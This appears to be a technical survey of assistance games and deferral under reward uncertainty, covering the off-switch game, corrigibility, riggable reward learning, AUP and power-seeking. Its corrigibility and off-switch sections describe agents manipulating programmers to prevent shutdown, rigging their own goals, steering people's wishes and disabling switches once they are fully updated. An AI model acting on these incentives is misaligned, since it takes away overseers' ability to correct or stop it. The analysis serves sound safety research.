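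$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average is over a known probability distribution for $\theta$ as well as over chance events. The model therefore uses probabilities, and it can accept a bad outcome under an unlikely $\theta$ that a worst-case planner would rule out.

The robot's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on $\theta$ itself. This is the same non-anticipativity condition as before, except that the information now comes from the human's behaviour. With a fixed model of that behaviour, the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem of acting step by step without seeing the full situation, because $\theta$ is hidden.

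*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with reward learning, in which one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on the estimate. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explains the difference with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it now, ask her about the filling when she comes home and then finish the pie. In the terms of adjustable optimization, the crust is a here-and-now decision, and the filling follows a decision rule that depends on her answer.

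A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot carry out this plan, because the plan involves asking a question after some of the work is done. Shah and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent when all communication comes first.

Shah adds that if a system plans its questions together with its actions, it asks only what can affect those actions. It has no reason to ask Alice what colour she would paint her house unless painting is likely to come up. The system can also learn by watching. If Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie, it can fetch a mixing bowl without asking. These are arguments about optimal systems, and Shah says the paper leaves open how to build them in practice. He also mentions that a system with an uncertain reward could maximize its worst-case reward instead of the average.

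*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses regret in a different sense. It studies a human and an assistant who interact many times, where the assistant sees only what the human does. Its *assistance regret* is the total value lost over all rounds compared with the best joint policies in hindsight. This measures how quickly the pair learns to work together, whereas the two-stage regret above is the largest loss that any single $\theta$ can cause. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this repeated setting.

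### Learning the reward at a random time

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) simplifies the assistance game to one that closely resembles the two-stage problem. In a *delayed-specification assistance game*, the human announces the complete reward function at a random time, and the system learns nothing about it before then. Afterwards the system does what is best for that reward, so the only question is how to act until the announcement.

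Turner proves that the value of the early behaviour is the sum of two terms. One is the reward the system collects before the announcement, averaged over all the rewards the human might have in mind. The other, which Turner calls *power*, is the average value the system could still achieve under those rewards from its state at the time of the announcement. Good early behaviour therefore balances immediate reward against the ability to pursue many possible goals later.

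If the announcement comes with the same probability $p$ in every period, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a known reward. Let $W(s)$ be the best average value from state $s$ before the system knows whether the announcement comes in this period. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward in that state, and let $\bar V^*(s)$ be the average value of acting optimally once the reward is known. If the next state is $s'$, then

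$$W(s) = p\,\bar V^*(s) + (1-p)\big(\bar R(s) + \gamma W(s')\big),$$

where the system chooses its action to make $W(s')$ as large as possible. It can thus act as though its reward were $(1-p)\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V^*(s)$ and its discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. General POMDPs are PSPACE-hard, but this problem is efficiently solvable.

To see what this implies, let A, B and C be permanent commitments that pay 10, 0 or 6 in every period, with two equally likely readings. While the system holds off, it earns nothing. Committing to C is worth $6/(1-\gamma)$, and holding off until the announcement is worth

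$$\frac{10\,\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-p))}.$$

Holding off is better if $p > 1.5\,(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $p$ must be above one sixth per period, which means an average wait of less than six periods. But if the system can leave C without penalty, it should choose C at once and switch to A or B after the announcement, because it then gets 6 while it waits and 10 afterwards.

Turner's result depends on the assumption that nothing the system does affects when the announcement comes. Turner warns that a system that preserves its own ability to pursue many goals might also prevent people from correcting it, or move out of their reach. Earlier, in *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed helping a person by increasing their control over the environment, without having the system infer their goal.

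The theory also clarifies an existing method for limiting side effects, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It gives a system its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen rewards. Turner shows that a similar penalty solves the delayed game when its weight is $p/(1-p)$, the odds of an announcement in each period. The thesis states that this weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, but the weight actually approaches 0. A weight near 0 agrees with Turner's main theorem, which implies that a system that expects almost never to learn the true reward should maximize the average reward.

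Turner tested AUP in two small grid environments. In one, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other it can bump into a person. After ten steps the agent learned the true reward, and Turner compared its score with that of an agent that had headed straight for the goal. Across 1,000 randomly generated rewards, AUP scored higher 78% of the time with the crate but only 49% of the time with the person. The test favoured AUP, because Turner generated the rewards used in the penalty in the same way as the true rewards.

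When the true reward penalized the side effect, AUP did better by 472 points with the crate and 495 with the person. Turner calls this unsurprising because the method was designed for such cases. When the true reward was the exact opposite, AUP lost only 2 and 20 points. The agent lost little by not pushing the crate at first, even when the human wanted it pushed, because the agent could still push it later.

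### Tests with larger sets of goals

Until recently, tests of assistance games used few possible goals. In Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, a person wants one of four coloured gems behind locked doors and may make an ambiguous request, such as asking for "the red key" when there are several. The assistant updates the probability of each goal from the person's words and movements, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. It was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and its judgements were close to those of human raters.

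To evaluate an action, this assistant calculates the action's cost for each possible goal as if that goal were known, then averages the results. It therefore acts as though it were certain to learn the goal right after the next step. This keeps options open, but the assistant sees no benefit in giving anything up to get an answer, since it expects to know the goal soon anyway. In the report example, it would put off choosing between A and B but assign no value to the question that settles the choice.

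*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house whose plan only the person can see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1 point. The assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, without knowing much else about the plan, but decorations depend on details that become clear only later.

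A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did not become more active as the plan became clearer, so its inaction only resembled deferral. In the new method, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. As in the original assistance games, the method maximizes expected reward.

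Laidlaw and colleagues first used two kinds of simulated person, one that imitates recorded players and one that also plans ahead. They tested the assistants on houses not used in training.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates players | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitates players | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
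| Imitates players | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Also plans ahead | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Also plans ahead | Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Also plans ahead | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, they also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitates a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players particularly liked that it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks itself.

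The assistant asked no questions, and in this game it rarely needed to. A wrong block loses a point, but removing it earns the point back, so a mistake wastes little more than time. Acting on a good guess and letting the person correct it is therefore a sensible way to get clarification. The experiment didn't test how such an assistant would behave if some of its early actions were permanent, which is when waiting matters most.

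## The case for deferring value-sensitive choices, premise by premise

The house-building assistant could act on its guesses because the player could undo its mistakes. The case for deferring concerns choices that people cannot undo, or can undo only at a high price. As in the two-stage problem, the system takes only actions that are acceptable under every candidate reward until the person has answered, and it postpones the choices on which the candidates disagree. The argument rests on five premises:

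1. The person will clarify what they want, early enough for the answer to matter.
2. The system's behaviour does not affect what the clarification says.
3. Some early actions are acceptable under every candidate reward.
4. Waiting costs less than it gains.
5. The system goes on deferring as it learns more.

The formal models mostly assume the first three. In practice, any of the five can fail.

### When no answer comes

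When the system had to shorten a report for an unknown audience, waiting was worth 9 because the system was sure to learn who would attend. If no answer comes, its best remaining option is to send C, the evenly shortened version, a day late, which is worth 5. Sending C immediately is worth 6, so a strict worst-case planner that cannot rule out silence does that. Minimizing the largest regret leads to the same choice, because after a day of silence the late C falls 5 short of the best result in hindsight, while C sent immediately falls 4 short.

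If probabilities are available, the system should wait when the chance of an answer is above one quarter, since an answer gains 3 and silence loses 1. If each further day of waiting loses another 1, the same comparison applies every morning. Silence usually makes a later answer less likely, because it suggests that the message went unread. The system should stop waiting and send C once the chance of an answer that day drops below one quarter.

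Often the system can send C now as a provisional version, keep the original and still ask its question. If the person never replies, they have a version worth 6, and if they do, the system replaces it with A or B, for a value of 9. This plan is never worse than sending C alone, but it fails if C cannot be recalled, for example because someone has printed and distributed it.

The expected waiting time matters a great deal when commitments are permanent. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider a designer who knows only the average time until the person reveals the true reward. They recommend assuming the same probability of an announcement in every period, because this assumes the least beyond that average. If the average is ten periods, the probability is 0.1 per period. In the earlier example with permanent commitments and a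 discount factor of 0.9, holding off required a probability above one sixth, so this system would commit to C. The premise is much safer in another of their examples, an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders, because customers will say what they want.

### Answers that the system can influence

In the two-stage model, the reward parameter $\theta$ is fixed before the system acts, and the answer only reveals it. This assumption fails if the system treats whatever people tell it as the definition of its goal, because its actions affect what they say.

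*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a child who takes up whatever career is recommended by the first parent it asks. Banking carries a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change which reward it learns on average. A stricter requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Then the true reward $R$ depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the history $h$ of actions and observations only provides evidence about those facts:

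$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agents train on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step costs 0.1. A standard agent counts half of each reward until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. A second agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. The scores in the table are based on the mother's answer for both agents.

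| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, true reward | Second agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent knows the answers in advance and the process is riggable. In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the full 10 counts only if it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because an answer would leave it with the goal with the lower reward. Instead, it goes straight for the money and counts half of the 10.

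In the third row, the agent cannot change the odds, because each parent says "banker" half the time. But it asks the father, who is closer, and follows his advice even when the mother would have disagreed. Only the last row has the uninfluenceable process that the premise requires.

One remedy is to define the goal by something outside the agent's control. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue what someone wrote there an hour ago, it cannot change its goal. If it must pursue what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it must pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the goal is again out of its reach. However, the researchers expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This creates a conflict between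 the first two premises, because the more freely people can correct a running system, the more opportunities it has to influence the corrections.

The system can reduce the problem by phrasing its question carefully. A busy person may say yes to "Shall I drop the chapters for managers?" without thinking, even if managers will attend. Judging by that reply, A is worth 9, but its true value is $-1$. "Who will attend?" is a safer question, because the system does not control who comes. But *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) notes that a proposal may change what people want as well as what they say. An assistant might then have reason to steer people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

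A system can also infer the wrong goal if it treats its own past actions as evidence about what the person wants. If it has done nothing so far, its inaction will suggest that the person wants something they don't need help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by letting their assistant update only on what the person does and says.

Besides influencing what a correction says, a system may influence whether it comes at all. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse an agent with a shutdown button. If the programmers do not press the button, the agent gets its ordinary reward. If they do, it gets a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. Suppose that the ordinary reward is 10 and the programmers press the button half of the time. The agent can spend 1 unit of ordinary reward on manipulating them, which lowers the probability of shutdown to 0.1 or raises it to 0.9.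 Without manipulation, it expects $5+0.5c$. Preventing shutdown gives

$$0.9\times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1+0.1c,$$

which is more if $c$ is below 7.75. Provoking shutdown gives $0.9+0.9c$, which is more if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low $c$ rewards the first kind of manipulation and a high $c$ the second.

Setting $c$ to 10, the most the agent could earn without shutdown, removes both incentives. The agent is then indifferent to the button, so it would not spend anything to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues also want a correctable agent to repair its safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. None of the proposals they examine meets all their requirements.

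### Doing nothing is also a choice

If a robot in a factory breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward, correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. Turner uses this example to explain why early actions should be reversible. However, doing nothing when in doubt isn't always safe.

Suppose a pipe bursts in a house while the owner is asleep, and the system that manages the house can't wake them. It can close the main valve, call an expensive emergency plumber, or do nothing. Doing nothing ruins the floor, which is bad under every candidate reward. Closing the valve is acceptable whatever the owner's other wishes are, because they can open it again in the morning. Whether the plumber is worth the money depends on the owner, and that decision can wait once the valve is closed.

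Some methods for limiting side effects treat inaction as the safe choice. In attainable utility preservation, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the best total the system can still achieve under the $i$-th of $n$ auxiliary rewards, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If one step of flooding would lower every $Q_i$ from 9 to 4, closing the valve incurs a penalty of $5\lambda$ and letting the water run incurs none. The absolute value penalizes the system for preserving its options as much as for destroying them.

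The penalty that Turner and colleagues derive for their delayed game has no absolute value. If $p$ is again the probability of an announcement in each period, the system should maximize

$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\; E\big[V^*(s^\varnothing) - V^*(s)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward, $V^*$ is the best value achievable under the true reward, and $s^\varnothing$ is the state that doing nothing would have led to. Closing the valve now earns a bonus. With $p=0.1$ and the same loss of 5, the bonus is about 0.56. In this formula, doing nothing only provides a reference point.

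The premise also becomes harder to satisfy as the list of candidates grows, because each new candidate can rule out actions but never permits new ones. For example, the owner might have arranged a pipe test that needs the water on all night. If an acceptable action may not cause any loss, then no action is acceptable, including closing the valve. A workable definition therefore has to tolerate small losses. The system could accept every action whose regret stays below some limit for each candidate, or choose the action with the smallest maximum regret if none meets the limit. Repeating the test costs much less than replacing the floor, so the system should still close the valve. But someone has to set these limits before the system knows what the owner values, and setting them is itself a judgement about values.

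### What a question is worth

Neth discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Not booking is worth 0. The booking's value to Alice is uncertain, and every value in some range from $-a$ to $b$ is equally likely. If Rob asks first, Alice declines whenever the value is negative. This happens with probability $a/(a+b)$ and saves $a/2$ on average, so when booking is the better guess, asking gains

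$$\frac{a^2}{2(a+b)}.$$

For a range from $-40$ to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. For a range from $-10$ to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5. How much Rob should pay for an answer, in lost time or in Alice's patience, depends heavily on the criterion he uses:

| Range of values | Most worth paying, by average value | Most worth paying, by largest regret | Most worth paying, by worst case |
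|---|---|---|---|
| $-40$ to 60 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| $-10$ to 90 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

Asking doesn't improve the outcome a worst-case planner can guarantee, because not booking already guarantees 0. This planner never books without asking, and never asks if asking lowers the payoff at all. A planner who minimizes regret wants to avoid losing 10 on a bad hotel, however unlikely that is. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, this planner asks in both cases, while a planner who maximizes the average payoff asks only in the first.

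The burden of asking adds up on a longer task. Suppose Rob has to make twenty bookings, each with a value between $-10$ and 90, and each question costs 1. By average value, asking about all of them gains 10 and costs 20, so he should ask about none. By regret, if Alice could dislike at most $k$ of the bookings, making them all without asking loses up to $10k$, so Rob should ask about all twenty if $k$ is 3 or more. Asking about only some would not help, because the bad bookings could all be among the others. But Rob can send Alice a single list and let her strike out what she does not want, which is worthwhile by both criteria if it costs her 3 in total.

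Context can make a question unnecessary. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' household tasks, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives. The assistant can work out how many to bring from the number of plates.

Rob may also mishear Alice's reply, mistaking a yes for a no or the reverse with probability $e$. The average value of asking then falls from 18 to $18-26e$ for the wide range, and from 40.5 to $40.5-41e$ for the other. Even if questions are free, Rob should book without asking once $e$ is above 31% in the first case, or above 1.2% in the second. The second threshold is much lower because Rob is already confident before he asks.

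Some planners would refuse free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but his proof assumes that the planner maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that AI systems may not meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a designer may want a system to give extra weight to bad outcomes or to use a range of probabilities when evidence is scarce.

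A variant of the report example shows that a system planning cautiously over a range of probabilities may prefer not to get clarification. A technical audience and an audience of managers are equally likely, and the system can send either A or a short summary worth 4.5 to everyone. A is worth 5 on average, so the system sends A. Now it finds a note that names the audience, but the chance that the note is right could be anything from 0 to 1, so after reading it the system must allow for any probability of a technical audience. If it judges each option by its lowest possible average, it then sends the summary, whichever audience the note names. Reading the note lowers the value from 5 to 4.5, so the system prefers not to read it.

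### Deferring once the system has learned

The hotel booking is an instance of the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, which is worth $U$ to a human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and then the human decides whether to let it act or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know $U$. If the human always makes the right choice, the robot's advantage from waiting over its best alternative is

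$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,E[\max(U,0)],\; E[\max(-U,0)]\,\big\}.$$

For the two hotel ranges this gives 8 and 0.5. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it has no drive to obey, because its goal depends on whether the action is good, and the human's decision reveals that.

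This reason to wait weakens as the robot learns more. If the robot is certain of $U$ and the human never errs, $\Delta$ is 0, so the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting. If the human might err, a robot that is certain of $U$ should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

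They also derive a formula for the cases in between. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the human lets it act with probability $\pi(U)$, which rises with $U$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on $U$, and it shrinks as the variance does. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. For a human who sometimes errs, enough evidence always makes $\Delta$ negative unless $\mu$ is 0. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion when the human first communicates preferences to the robot. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

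In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those and decide for itself. Critics have generalized this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, to Russell's group at Berkeley, and illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so that is all it has a reason to learn from people.

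Soares and colleagues had made a similar point in 2015. They describe an agent whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

In the report example, the system might read the invitations, find that the audience is technical and delete the managers' chapters without asking. Deleting them is worth 10, which is more than asking is worth, and does no harm if the two readings cover everything the person might want. But the person might have wanted only the spelling corrected. That reading isn't among the system's possibilities, so no evidence can lead it there. If the person tries to stop it, the system can only treat this as the person's mistake.

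A defender of the approach can answer that deference is not valuable for its own sake. If the candidate rewards include the true one and the system learns well, then by the time it stops asking it knows what the person wants, and interrupting it would only make things worse for them. On this view, the objection concerns the list of candidates and the quality of the learning, which are difficulties for any method that learns what people want. This answer is sound as far as it goes, but it gives up an important advantage of the off switch. People want to be able to stop a system because they may have left something out when they specified its goals, and deference that depends on a complete list fails when they need it most.

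Keeping the system artificially uncertain can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Adding uncertainty strengthened the robot's reason to wait but lowered the value it created, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

A designer can instead make "stop when told to" a hard constraint, which the system must satisfy under every candidate reward. Compliance then no longer depends on how uncertain the system is. But the constraint applies only once someone has told the system to stop, and the system still has a reason to prevent anyone from giving that instruction, as in the shutdown button calculation. The designer would therefore also have to rule out manipulation. Soares and colleagues doubt that a list of penalties can do this, arguing that a capable system would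 look for ways of influencing people that the list does not cover.

Even if the system knows exactly what the person values, it still has one reason to ask, which is that the person may know facts that it does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to this case. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code to do it. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, either the old or the new. Only the assistant knows which version the code needs, and only the person knows which version they have. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

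| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and says nothing about the code, the person's best reply is yes with the new version and no with the old one. The average value is $(-1+5)/4=1$. The assistant does better by asking only about code for the new version and running code for the old version without asking, since the worst that old-version code can do is fail harmlessly. This plan gives $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$, and no other plan does as well. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

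Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows no more than the person can always defer at no loss, and that one that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the best assistant can defer less often when the person has more information, when the assistant has less, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of information, even though these changes seem bound to encourage deference.

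Full communication avoids this, because a person who is told everything the assistant has observed can make every decision. In the example, the assistant only has to say which version the code is for. The person then agrees exactly when the versions match, and the average value rises to $(3+5)/4=2$. Questions carry no penalty in this model, but when the task is long, explaining everything the assistant has found can take up a lot of the person's time.
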